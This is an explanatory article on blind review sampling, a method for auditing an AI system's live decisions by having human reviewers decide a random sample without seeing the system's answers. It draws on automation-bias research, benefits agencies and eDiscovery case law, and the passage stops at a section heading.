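# Blind review sampling: auditing an AI system's decisions in use and keeping reviewers able to catch its errors

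## What blind review sampling is and what it is for

Blind review sampling is a way to audit an AI system while it is in use. Human reviewers decide a random sample of the system's live cases without seeing what the system decided. An auditor then compares their decisions with the system's to estimate how often the system is wrong. Regularly deciding cases unaided may also help the reviewers stay good at it.

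### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a benefits agency has an AI system that decides 100,000 claims a month, approving 90,000 and refusing 10,000. Each month, the agency's 20 reviewers go through a random sample of 1,000 claims, 50 each.

One of the refused claims was from a warehouse worker who asked for three weeks of sick pay. The system had found a medical certificate for only two of those weeks. Her claim was randomly selected for review. The reviewer saw what the system had, which was her form, the documents she sent in and the rules in force that day, but not the decision, a risk score or the refusal letter. The reviewer noticed a second certificate, scanned upside down behind the first, and approved the claim.

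The agency now has two conflicting decisions on one claim. A senior colleague reads the file and decides in the worker's favour, a step known as adjudication. This decision becomes the reference decision, which the agency treats as correct when it scores the machine. The agency records a machine error and pays the worker.

If the second certificate had belonged to somebody else, the mistake would have been the reviewer's. So the disagreement rate (the share of sampled cases on which reviewer and machine differ) is not the same as the error rate (the share of all the machine's decisions that are wrong). A reviewer's mistake on a case the machine got right raises the disagreement rate, while a mistake that both make is not counted in it. For this reason, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, advise auditors to re-examine a random sample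 of the cases on which reviewer and machine agreed.

Giving the reviewer the same evidence as the system also narrows what counts as an error. If the worker's employer had reported the wrong dates, the reviewer would probably have repeated the system's mistake. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes a broader check on unemployment benefits. Investigators rebuild each sampled claim from facts they verify with claimants, employers and third parties, so they can catch bad evidence as well as bad decisions. The claims are chosen at random, but the review is hardly blind, because an investigator reviewing a denied claim examines only the type of issue on which the state denied it and so has to know about the denial.

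The best precedent for blind review sampling comes from litigation and has nearly all of the procedure's parts. The order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (U.S. District Court, N.D. Illinois, 2018) covered parties searching large stores of documents, sometimes with software that excluded documents before any lawyer read them. A party that used such software had to draw three random samples: 500 documents it had found relevant, 500 that a human reviewer had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded. It then combined all 3,000 into one set without marking where each came from. A lawyer who knew the case coded the set without access to the earlier coding. The party then compared the new codes with the old ones and estimated recall, the share of all relevant documents that the search had found. If the two sides could not agree on whether the search was complete, a special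 master appointed to the case decided.

Researchers use the same design on a small scale. For *TensorBound* (2026), a study of failures in the software that compiles and runs AI models, two people checked 600 records in three samples of 200 to validate an initial round of exclusions. Each reviewer's packet left out the model's decisions, its stated reasons and the other reviewer's labels.

### Two kinds of error, one of them quiet

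A system that answers yes or no can be wrong in two ways. If "yes" means approving a claim, a false positive is a claim the system approved but should have refused, and a false negative is one it refused but should have approved. In a bank's fraud detector, "yes" means fraud, so a false positive is a legitimate payment that the bank blocks. The more harmful error also depends on the system. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) contrasts the annoyance of a blocked payment, a false positive, with the harm of a missed breast cancer, a false negative.

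Suppose that 1,800 of the agency's 90,000 approvals and 1,000 of its 10,000 refusals are wrong. The wrongly refused claimants have a reason to appeal, but those who were wrongly approved don't, and many of them will not know that they were paid in error. An agency that counts its errors by counting successful appeals will therefore find some of the 1,000 wrong refusals and almost none of the 1,800 wrong approvals.

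Even for refusals, appeals give a poor count of errors. American health insurers often require approval before treatment, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* gives figures for one large market, whether a person or a machine made the decision. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those, or about 9% of all denials. If every reversal marks an error, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 9% and 98%, because nobody contested the other 88.5%. The reversal rate doesn't show how many of those were wrong, since people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. The rate also varies between markets. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* puts it at 67% in Medicare Advantage and 47% in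 Medicaid managed care.

A random sample of refusals closes this gap. The U.S. Department of Labor has checked samples of paid unemployment claims for mistakes since 1988 but added denied claims only in August 2001. *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief from the workers' rights campaign group NELP, draws on the samples of denied claims and reports that between 9% and 19% of denials over ten years were improper, a figure that appeals alone could not have produced.

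### How it differs from other human checks

Many organisations already have people check AI decisions, most commonly by showing a person the machine's answer and asking them to approve it. This has an advantage over sampling because an alert reviewer can stop any wrong decision before it takes effect. But the approval rate is nearly worthless as a measure of the system's accuracy. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence, and EDPS cites an external audit which found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That could mean that the system was very accurate or that officers had stopped checking, and there is good evidence that seeing an answer sways the reviewer. A heavy workload also makes careful checking harder. If each of the agency's 20 reviewers has 140 working hours a month, approving all 100,000 claims leaves them about 100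 seconds for each.

Other organisations send people only the cases that the system flags as doubtful. This is a sensible use of scarce attention, but reviewers learn nothing about the unflagged cases, which may be nearly all of them. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She ran eight configurations, which differed in features such as the prompt and the output format, and applied the same rule to all of them, referring any answer with a score below 0.99 to a human.

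The share of answers referred to humans ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the configuration. In the configuration that referred 0.9%, 68.7% of the unreferred answers matched the human coders' labels, compared with 68.5% of all answers, so the flag barely separated answers that matched from those that didn't. The default configuration did better. It referred 36.0% of answers, and 83.6% of the rest matched, though about one in six still did not. Yorke took the score from a point in the output that sometimes came before the final answer, and a better score might well improve the choice of which answers to refer. But someone who saw only the referred answers could not have told which configuration worked better.

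Using another AI model to flag cases does not solve the problem. Abou Mrad and colleagues discuss AI "judges", models that grade what other models write, and cite a test of eight judge designs on clinical notes. The judges were good at spotting facts that someone had added or altered, but did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact missing. If a judge passes a note that is missing an instruction to seek emergency care when chest pain returns, no clinician reviews the note, and the error does not appear in the record of flagged cases. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore advise reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases, without telling the auditors the judge's verdict.

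In a third arrangement, people check whichever cases they like. This is worth keeping because a supervisor with good instincts may find a kind of failure that a random sample of 1,000 would miss for years. But the results don't give a reliable error rate. A supervisor who looks for odd claims will find a higher error rate than the system's average, and one who picks quick, clear claims will find a lower one. In Yorke's experiment, selecting only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed raised the default configuration's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels.

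### Why a sample has to do

Having people decide every case blind would settle all of this, but it would take too many staff. At ten minutes a claim, the agency's 100,000 claims would take some 16,700 hours a month, or about 119 full-time staff, leaving the agency little use for the AI system. The sample of 1,000 takes each reviewer a little over eight hours. Real volumes can be even larger. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention one vendor whose software drafts notes for more than a million medical encounters a week. Sampling remains practical at such volumes because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many cases people review, and hardly at all on how many the AI system decided.

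Sampling does not protect the people outside the sample. On the assumed figures, a random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about ten of the month's 1,000 wrong refusals, and the other 990 or so would stand until the claimants appealed or the agency traced the cause. EDPS makes this objection and adds that errors may go unnoticed in groups that the system serves badly. It also calls sampling "inherently retrospective", because people review decisions that have already taken effect.

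*Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) published in December 2025, describes a model that picks out requests for advance benefit payments with a high risk of fraud. Staff receive these requests mixed with control cases from a random sample. They see no risk rating, aren't told that a model made the referral, and decide before any money is paid. DWP compares outcomes in the two groups and concludes that the model is around three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. That ratio measures how well the model concentrates risky requests and is not an error rate, though the control cases can be used to estimate how much the model misses.

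### Measuring the machine and exercising the reviewer

The case for using blind review as practice rests on a worry that reviewers will lose their competence. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, argues that overseers stay competent by doing the work, which the AI system now does instead. It recommends structured work without the system, just as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot. The article argues from this comparison and does not test the remedy on office workers. Skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, is a separate question with its own evidence. A reviewer who decides 50 claims a month without the system's help is doing some of the work the article recommends.

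One sample can to some degree both measure the system's errors and keep reviewers in practice, but a sample that is good for measurement gives fairly poor practice. Of a reviewer's 50 random claims, about 45 will be approvals and five refusals, and on the assumed figures the system will have got only one or two wrong. For practice, the agency would include more refusals, more difficult files and some rare types of claim, and would tell reviewers soon afterwards how they had done. It would also give every reviewer a regular share, including the weaker ones, whereas for measurement alone it might sensibly give all 1,000 claims to its five most accurate reviewers.

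Mixing the two carelessly spoils the measurement. If the agency fills the month's sample with difficult refusals to keep its staff in practice, the disagreement rate will rise even though the system has not changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend analysing targeted high-risk samples separately from random ones, and the same rule suits practice cases. The agency can also use its random sample of 1,000 for practice and add harder claims, as long as it excludes them from the error estimate or corrects for how it chose them.

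## Hiding the machine's decision from the reviewer

People who see a machine's answer before giving their own tend to move towards it. Accepting a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong is called automation bias. In an audit, this bias hides the errors that the auditor is looking for. On the figures assumed earlier, about 28 of the agency's 1,000 sampled claims would be machine errors. If reviewers saw the machine's decisions and agreed with half of the wrong ones, the agency would count 14 errors and report an error rate of 1.4% instead of the true 2.8%.

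### How a displayed answer changes human judgement

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect on an audit in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They asked paid online workers to label 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccines with themes from a list of 20. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. Three other groups saw the themes GPT-4 had chosen, one group as plain text, one as text marked as coming from AI, and one already highlighted in the form.

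Without suggestions, the workers' majority picked 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, it picked between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. Schroeder and colleagues then scored the same GPT-4 labels against both sets of human labels, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the model's labels were right with how many of the right labels it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed the findings about the conversations. Unaided workers identified four quotes in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while workers who saw the plain-text suggestions identified 19.

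The task was subjective and the unaided workers often disagreed with each other, so the experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. Some suggestions may have helped the workers notice themes they had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues also accept that experts might be harder to sway than crowdworkers.

In mammography the readers are experts, and each case has a correct answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced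 radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so each gap combines the help of a right suggestion with the harm of a wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on clinical reasoning, warns against applying them to practice, because the system was simulated and so many of its suggestions were wrong. The gaps could be smaller in practice if radiologists trust a real tool less than the simulated one, or larger if they check it less because it is so rarely wrong.

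In a later study of a commercial tool, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On 14 cancers that the tool had missed, the median reader caught 71% without it and 39% with it. But on 14 healthy cases where the tool had raised a false alarm, readers correctly cleared 21% without it and 39% with it. The low suspicion scores attached to some of the false alarms may have reassured them. This was a small pilot, but it suggests that a tool's failure to flag a problem can mislead reviewers more than a false alarm does. If so, the agency's reviewers would be most likely to miss wrong approvals when they can see the decision, and few people appeal against those anyway.

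False alarms did mislead some readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine people reading brain scans. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers called it unremarkable in 63.3% of readings with or without AI. Experience seems to have protected readers fully in this study but only partly in mammography. However, each of the aneurysm study's percentages is based on only 30 readings.

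Where people think an answer came from also matters. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's answers were correct, so the teachers could easily work out the right mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the others read that an AI system had. Where the work deserved 8, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points off if they thought a colleague had marked it and 1.6 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the estimated gap was 0.3 points, or 22%. Where the work deserved 2, the label made no detectable difference.

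Every teacher saw a mark, so the experiment tests the effect of the AI label, not the effect of seeing a mark. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), a summary for general readers, stresses that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most. The paper makes a weaker claim because its estimates for some of these groups are too imprecise to tell apart.

People can also react in the opposite way and reject information because it comes from an algorithm. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. The effect of showing reviewers the machine's decisions varies in strength and sometimes in direction, so an auditor can't reliably correct for it afterwards.

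### What to hide, and how leaks show up

Removing the machine's decision from the screen is easy, but many other places in a case file can reveal it, and these are harder to deal with. Some information other than decisions can also sway a reviewer.

| What to hide | How it can leak | What a leak looks like in the data |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | A refusal letter or "closed" flag left in the file | Reviewers repeat the machine's errors, and disagreements rise once someone removes the flag |
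| The score | A colour band, or a list sorted by risk | Reviewers refuse more claims near the top of a sorted list than they do when the same claims are shuffled |
| The explanation | A machine-written summary, or highlighted passages | Reviewers' notes echo the summary, and reviewers open only the pages it mentions |
| The reason for selection | A batch made up only of refusals, or a covering email | The same claim gets different decisions in different batches |
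| Other reviewers' answers | Notes, initials or a shared spreadsheet | Second reviewers agree with the first far more often when they can see the first answer |
| Traces of the outcome | Payment status, queue name, file name or date of last change | Someone who sees only these fields guesses the decision better than chance |

Leaving the machine's explanation in the packet saves time, but it can discourage the reviewer from checking the evidence. If the sick-pay claimant's packet had opened with a machine-written line saying that she had certificates for two weeks, the reviewer would have had little reason to look behind the first certificate for a second one.

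The reason cases were selected can affect reviewers even when it doesn't reveal the machine's decision on a particular case. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists without AI help read a set of screening exams that contained far more cancers than usual. They caught markedly more of the cancers than the original screeners had, but also raised markedly more false alarms. Finding so many cancers may have made them suspicious, or they may have raised alarms more freely because a mistake wouldn't harm a patient. Reviewers at an agency may likewise judge a batch of suspect claims differently than they would judge the same claims in an ordinary week.

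Seeing a colleague's answer can also bias a reviewer. The teachers in Greece left much of the error in the harsh mark uncorrected even when they believed a colleague had given it, although no group marked the work unaided for comparison. Giving several reviewers the same hint also makes them agree with one another, and that agreement is easily mistaken for reliability. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five unaided workers agreed with GPT-4 on 8% of its labels. That rose to 38% when the form came already highlighted.

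Reviewers' own AI tools can also undermine blinding. Schroeder and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 as well as GPT-4 and found that the two models' labels matched each other more closely (an F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched the unaided workers' labels (0.44 and 0.47). If other models resemble each other in the same way, a reviewer who asks a chatbot for help may repeat the audited system's mistakes, even if a different company built the chatbot.

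Before using its review packets, an agency can test whether they reveal the machine's decisions. It could take 50 approved and 50 refused claims, strip out the evidence, and ask someone to guess each decision from what is left, such as dates and file names. Random guessing would get about 50 right, so a score of 70 would mean something left in the packets reveals the decision. The even split matters because in an ordinary sample, where nine claims in ten are approvals, answering "approved" every time would score 90%.

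Reviewers' answers can also reveal a leak, especially when a decision has more than two possible outcomes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted automation bias only when a trainee gave the same wrong answer as the AI. Similarly, if a system awards the wrong benefit payment and the reviewer writes down exactly the same sum, the reviewer may have seen the system's answer, or a misleading document may have led both to the same mistake. To separate the two explanations, the agency could give a random half of its sampled claims an extra check for traces of the system's decision, then compare how often reviewers disagree with the system in each half. Less disagreement in the half without the extra check would point to a leak.

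### The Universal Credit advances model

DWP, Britain's benefits department, routinely hides some of these things from its reviewers. New claimants of Universal Credit, a benefit, can ask for an advance if they can't cover their bills before the first payment. DWP's model flags some of these requests, and staff decide them mixed with randomly chosen control cases. The staff don't see a risk rating or know that a model made the referral.

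According to its fairness assessment of July 2025, DWP combines random samples of requests that the model rated low risk and high risk, in equal proportions. It does this to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects, and to monitor the fraud that the model misses. DWP compares how often staff confirm fraud among the model's high-risk requests with how often they confirm it in the combined sample, and concludes that the model is 2.9 times as effective.

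Because staff couldn't see the ratings, this is fairly good evidence that the model's score helps to predict which requests staff will refuse. The figure of 2.9 is harder to interpret. If staff refuse a share *h* of high-risk requests and a share *l* of low-risk ones, they would refuse (*h* + *l*)/2 of an even mixture. The refusal rate for high-risk requests would then be 2*h*/(*h* + *l*) times the rate for the mixture, which can't exceed 2 even if staff never refuse a low-risk request. DWP presumably got 2.9 by weighting the two halves by their true shares of all requests, but the assessment doesn't describe this step.

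The ratio also doesn't show how much fraud the model misses. If the weighted sample represents all requests, the model's recall is 2.9 times the share of requests that it flags. A model that flagged 2% of requests would catch about 6% of those that staff would refuse, while one that flagged 20% would catch 58%. In its transparency record, DWP withholds how widely it uses the model, so outsiders can't calculate the recall. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* (2025), by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, says that the model scores almost a million requests a year but doesn't say how many it flags.

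The savings seem small. DWP told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, through about 7,000 refusals. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP did not clarify whether this exceeded its spending on the model.

DWP's measure of fraud is also weak, because it treats a referral as correct if staff refuse the request and has no separate check on the staff. Hiding the risk rating removes the model's influence on them but not their own prejudices. For example, the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff refused the two groups at about the same rate once referred. The model may have picked out risky requests equally well in both groups, or staff may have been too quick to refuse non-UK nationals. IMA, the body that monitors EU citizens'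 rights in Britain, took no further action after DWP gave assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). Those assurances are about the model's inputs, so they do not show whether staff judged the two groups by the same standard.

Random selection can delay or wrongly deny payments to honest claimants. Requests that no fraud control had picked out were typically paid on the same day, and high-risk requests that staff approved were typically paid a day later. These figures are medians, so they don't show how long the slowest cases took. DWP gives no separate figure for the low-risk requests it chose at random, but they go through the same review and probably wait about as long. Even a day can matter to people who have asked for money because they can't wait for their first payment. A reviewer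 might also wrongly refuse a request that the model would have let through, though the claimant can ask again and the refusal doesn't automatically end the underlying benefit claim.

The invented agency avoids this delay because it reviews claims only after the system's decisions have taken effect.

### Deciding before the reveal

A reviewer can see the machine's decision after making their own, as long as the order is fixed. In the agency's case, the reviewer opens the packet, reads the evidence and records a decision with a short reason and a level of confidence. The software saves this with the time and locks it before showing the system's decision. The reviewer may then add a second answer in a separate field, but can't change the first.

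The agency computes the disagreement rate only from the answers reviewers give before seeing the machine's decision. If it let later answers replace these, the review would no longer be blind. Disagreements go to adjudication, and revealing the machine's decision can also give reviewers feedback.

Reviewers' second answers, given after they see the AI's output, are still useful if reviewers explain them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology trainees assessed mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their assessments. When they changed their rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly among noticing something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An agency should ask reviewers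 which piece of evidence changed their mind. An adjudicator can check an answer like "I missed the certificate on page six", whereas "the system is usually right" only shows that the reviewer deferred to the system.

If reviewers see the machine's decision after reviewing each claim, they will learn patterns in its decisions and may start to anticipate them, or to avoid disagreements they would have to justify. Showing the decisions only at the end of a batch reduces this risk, but reviewers will then remember the early claims less well.

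### Is blind review too slow, and does it waste useful help?

Blind review takes longer in some settings. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the average reading time from 21 seconds to 13. But in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, workers took 54 seconds per quote unaided and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. AuntMinnie reports that readers in the Nottingham study took longer over mammograms with many AI prompts than over those with none.

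Even if showing reviewers the machine's decisions cut the time they spend on the audit sample by 38%, each reviewer would save only a little over three hours a month, and nobody could trust the resulting error rate. The agency can still let staff use the machine's output on the other 99,000 claims.

Seeing the machine's output often improves a reviewer's judgement, and this objection to hiding it is harder to answer. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers sorted exam questions by the kind of thinking each demands, with suggestions from a model that was right 95% of the time. They tended to follow the model and became more accurate. The breast screening study had more mixed results. AI support raised specificity (the share of healthy cases that readers correctly cleared) by 28% but lowered sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) by 7%.

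A reviewer's decision can be accurate without being independent, however. Suppose the agency's system is right on 97.2% of claims and an unaided reviewer on 95%. A reviewer who copied the system would be right more often than one who worked alone, but the audit would find no errors, because the copied answers would be wrong on exactly the claims the audit is meant to find. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review, describes a similar pattern in pathology, where an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

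The objection is stronger when unaided people are poor judges. If two competent reviewers often disagree about the same claim, blinding won't make either of them a good reference. The agency would need more reviewers per claim or better evidence, and the reveal can help by pointing to documents that everyone missed.

A warning about AI errors is a poor substitute for hiding a decision that the reviewer doesn't need to see, though some prefer it. The experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) suggest that a warning makes people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. In one of them, 93% of people who had been warned later said that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told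 that the system was unreliable. A warning is easy to give and makes sense for staff who have to work with the machine's output.

### When the reviewer has to see the machine's output

Complete blinding is impossible when reviewers are checking the machine's output itself, such as a letter. But the agency can still hide which system or version wrote the letter, how confident the system was, why the letter is in the sample, and how an AI judge and colleagues rated it. If staff still write some letters themselves, the agency can mix these in unlabelled. One reason to do so is that Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label alone made teachers less willing to correct a harsh mark.

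The agency can also have reviewers write down what a letter must contain before they read it. For a refusal letter, the reviewer looks at the claim and lists items such as the reason for refusal, the missing document and the deadline for appeal, then opens the letter and compares it with the list. This helps the reviewer notice omissions, which are easy to miss in text that reads well. In an opinion article for the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam gives the example of a chatbot that explains correctly who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because everything in it is true, and another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the scheme.

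Having the reviewer list the requirements for a letter usually works better than having them write a full letter for comparison, because two good letters can differ in almost every sentence and most of those differences are not errors.

The method also applies to AI agents, which carry out a series of actions. Suppose the agency uses one to handle changes of address. It reads the claimant's message, edits the record and sends a confirmation. The reviewer would first see the message, the rules and the original record, and would write down what should happen. The reviewer would then see the log of the agent's actions and the record as the agent left it. The agent's closing summary should stay hidden at this stage, because a line such as "address updated successfully" is a claim for the reviewer to check.

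This blinding is only partial, because reviewers may recognise a machine's style and fluent writing can be persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that confident language from generative models makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly. Reviewers should see the agent's stated reasons only after recording a verdict on its actions. The reasons are still worth reading because some faults may not be visible anywhere else, such as when the agent changes the right address but relies on a message from the wrong person.

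## Drawing the sample

Blinding keeps each review independent, but the results apply to the whole system only if the reviewed cases are representative of the rest. A mistake in choosing the cases can halve or double the estimated error rate, and reviewing more cases chosen the same way doesn't correct it.

### From the list of decisions to the sample

The agency starts by defining what counts as one decision. The system may check a claim several times, for example when the claimant sends a missing document. If each check has its own entry in the records, a claim checked three times has three chances of entering the sample. Claims checked repeatedly are probably the difficult ones, so the estimated error rate will be too high.

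The agency could instead count one decision per claim, namely the system's last approval or refusal before staff changed it. Many databases keep only a claim's current status, which can hide the system's errors. If staff overturned a wrong refusal on appeal, for example, the database now shows only "approved".

Gilbert (2018) settled the same question for documents in the court order described earlier, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*. He told the parties to remove exact copies before searching, and he counted an email attachment as relevant only if it was relevant in its own right.

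The definition also determines whether the sample measures the AI system alone or the system together with the staff who review its output. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, re-examined a law firm's test in which a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents and an older machine-learning tool found 64%. The firm had credited the generative tool with every relevant document it picked, but the older tool only with those that junior lawyers had also marked as relevant. Without the lawyers' review, the generative tool found 88% and the older one 97%, though the older one had picked about three-quarters of the collection. When the lawyers' review was applied to both tools, the figures were 60% and 64%.

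Next, the agency builds the sampling frame, the complete list of decisions from which it will draw the sample. A decision that isn't on the list can't enter the sample. Suppose the software closes 3,000 incomplete applications a month without recording them as refusals. The applicants get no money, and some of them probably did send the documents that the software failed to find, but the audit will never look at their cases. The agency can catch such gaps by comparing its list with a separate count, such as the number of applications received by post and online. It should be able to account for every application that is neither on the list nor awaiting a decision.

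An incomplete sampling frame can hide many errors. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn about keyword searches that discard documents before anyone reviews them. If the search keeps 70% of the relevant documents and reviewers recognise 70% of those, the whole process finds only 49%, but a sample drawn from the documents the search kept would show 70%. People are also bad at noticing the loss. Grossman and Cormack cite a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found 20% on average.

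The same multiplication applies to AI tools. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) estimates that software must find perhaps 85% to 95% of relevant documents if the whole process, including human review, is to find 70% to 80%.

Gilbert's order deals with only part of this problem. The parties had to disclose how they had narrowed their collections and which files they couldn't open, but the sampling procedure assumes that the collection is already complete. A random sample also supports conclusions only about the set it was drawn from. The law firm's test used 45,004 documents from a collection of 1.4 million. The firm had not chosen them at random, so Cormack and Grossman caution that the results may not hold for the rest.

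The agency then sets the period the sample will cover, before seeing any results. Reviewing only the first 1,000 claims of the month would miss later changes, such as a rush before a deadline or a software update. If there is an update mid-month, the agency should estimate the error rate separately before and after it. A worse mistake is to stop sampling as soon as the error rate looks acceptable. The measured rate moves up and down by chance as reviews come in, so an agency that stops at a low point will usually report a rate that is too low.

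Changing the sample size partway through is harmless if the change follows a rule set in advance. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia set such a rule in *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020). It required parties to review 300 documents they had marked relevant, then calculate how many rejected documents to sample. The second sample had to be large enough to reduce the margin of error to three percentage points, but was capped at 2,500 documents.

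The agency freezes the list, numbers the claims and has a computer pick the sample at random. Random number software starts from a value called a seed, and the same list, software and seed always produce the same sample, so anyone can check the draw later. Someone outside the team that runs the system should choose the seed, and only after the agency has frozen the list. Otherwise the team could try several seeds and keep the sample it liked best. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) advises recording the selection method at the time, along with the sample size, the reviewers, their criteria and the results.

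Taking every hundredth claim, a common shortcut, can badly skew the sample. If the system works in batches of 100 and leaves the most complicated claim in each batch until last, the auditor could end up with only complicated claims.

The last step is to review every claim in the sample, including those that are hard to check. Suppose the agency can't find the files for 50 of its 1,000 sampled claims, and reviewers find 27 errors in the other 950. The sample's error rate is 2.7% if the decisions on those 50 claims were all right, and 7.7% if they were all wrong. If the agency replaced the 50 with claims whose files it could find and didn't disclose this, it would report about 2.8% and hide the possibility that the true rate is much higher. The missing claims may have a higher error rate than the rest, because whatever lost the documents may also have caused the system to decide wrongly.

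The same applies when a reviewer skips a difficult claim and takes the next one. The agency should pass difficult claims to a senior reviewer and search for missing files. It should report any claims it still can't settle as unresolved, and give the range of possible error rates, depending on how many of those claims the AI got wrong.

### Random and targeted review

In a targeted review, people look where they expect to find errors. Suppose a supervisor hears about the sick-pay claimant whose second certificate was scanned upside down. The supervisor searches the month's refusals for other upside-down pages and sends 200 of those refusals to reviewers, who find that 50 were wrong. The agency can then pay those 50 people and fix the fault. Its random sample of 1,000 claims would contain only about ten wrong refusals of any kind.

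The law firm's test shows how large this advantage can be, although its reviewers were looking for relevant documents rather than errors. An expert read 1,000 documents chosen at random and found that 73 (7.3%) were relevant. Of the documents the generative tool picked, 28.6% were relevant, so someone reading only those would have found relevant documents about four times as fast. But that reader would not have learned that 7.3% of the collection was relevant or that the tool had missed about 12% of the relevant documents, because both figures came from the random sample.

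The agency also cannot get the overall error rate by pooling the two reviews, because the result would depend on how many upside-down pages the supervisor happened to send. If its random sample contains 28 errors, adding the targeted claims gives 78 errors in 1,200 reviews, or 6.5%, when the true rate is 2.8%.

To use both random and targeted samples, the agency draws the random sample first, from the complete list of claims, and then adds the targeted claims. It records why it selected each claim in a file that reviewers can't open. It puts all the claims in one shuffled queue, because reviewers may judge suspect claims differently when they see them as a batch. It computes the overall error rate from the random sample alone. If a claim is in both samples, a reviewer decides it once and the result counts in both.

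Leaving suspicious claims out of the random draw makes the error rate look too low, even if someone is already checking those claims. Suppose the agency sets aside 5,000 suspicious claims that contain half of the month's 2,800 errors. A random sample of the remaining 95,000 would show an error rate of about 1.5%, a little over half the true rate. To recover the true rate, the agency would also have to review the suspicious claims, or a random sample of them, and add the errors from both groups.

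Some software already mixes random and targeted cases. Lewis, Naslund and Thompson (2016), in *Electronic review of documents*, an American patent, describe a method that inserts randomly selected documents among those an AI model scores highest. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, studied a commercial tool that filled its queue with 70% top-scoring documents, 20% with middling scores and 10% chosen at random. They criticise this as a waste of reviewers' time, which is fair if the only aim is to find relevant documents quickly. The random tenth could help show what the scores miss, as long as the software records which documents it chose at random. But if it draws them from the documents that nobody has reviewed yet, they represent only those documents, not the whole collection.

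### Strata and weights

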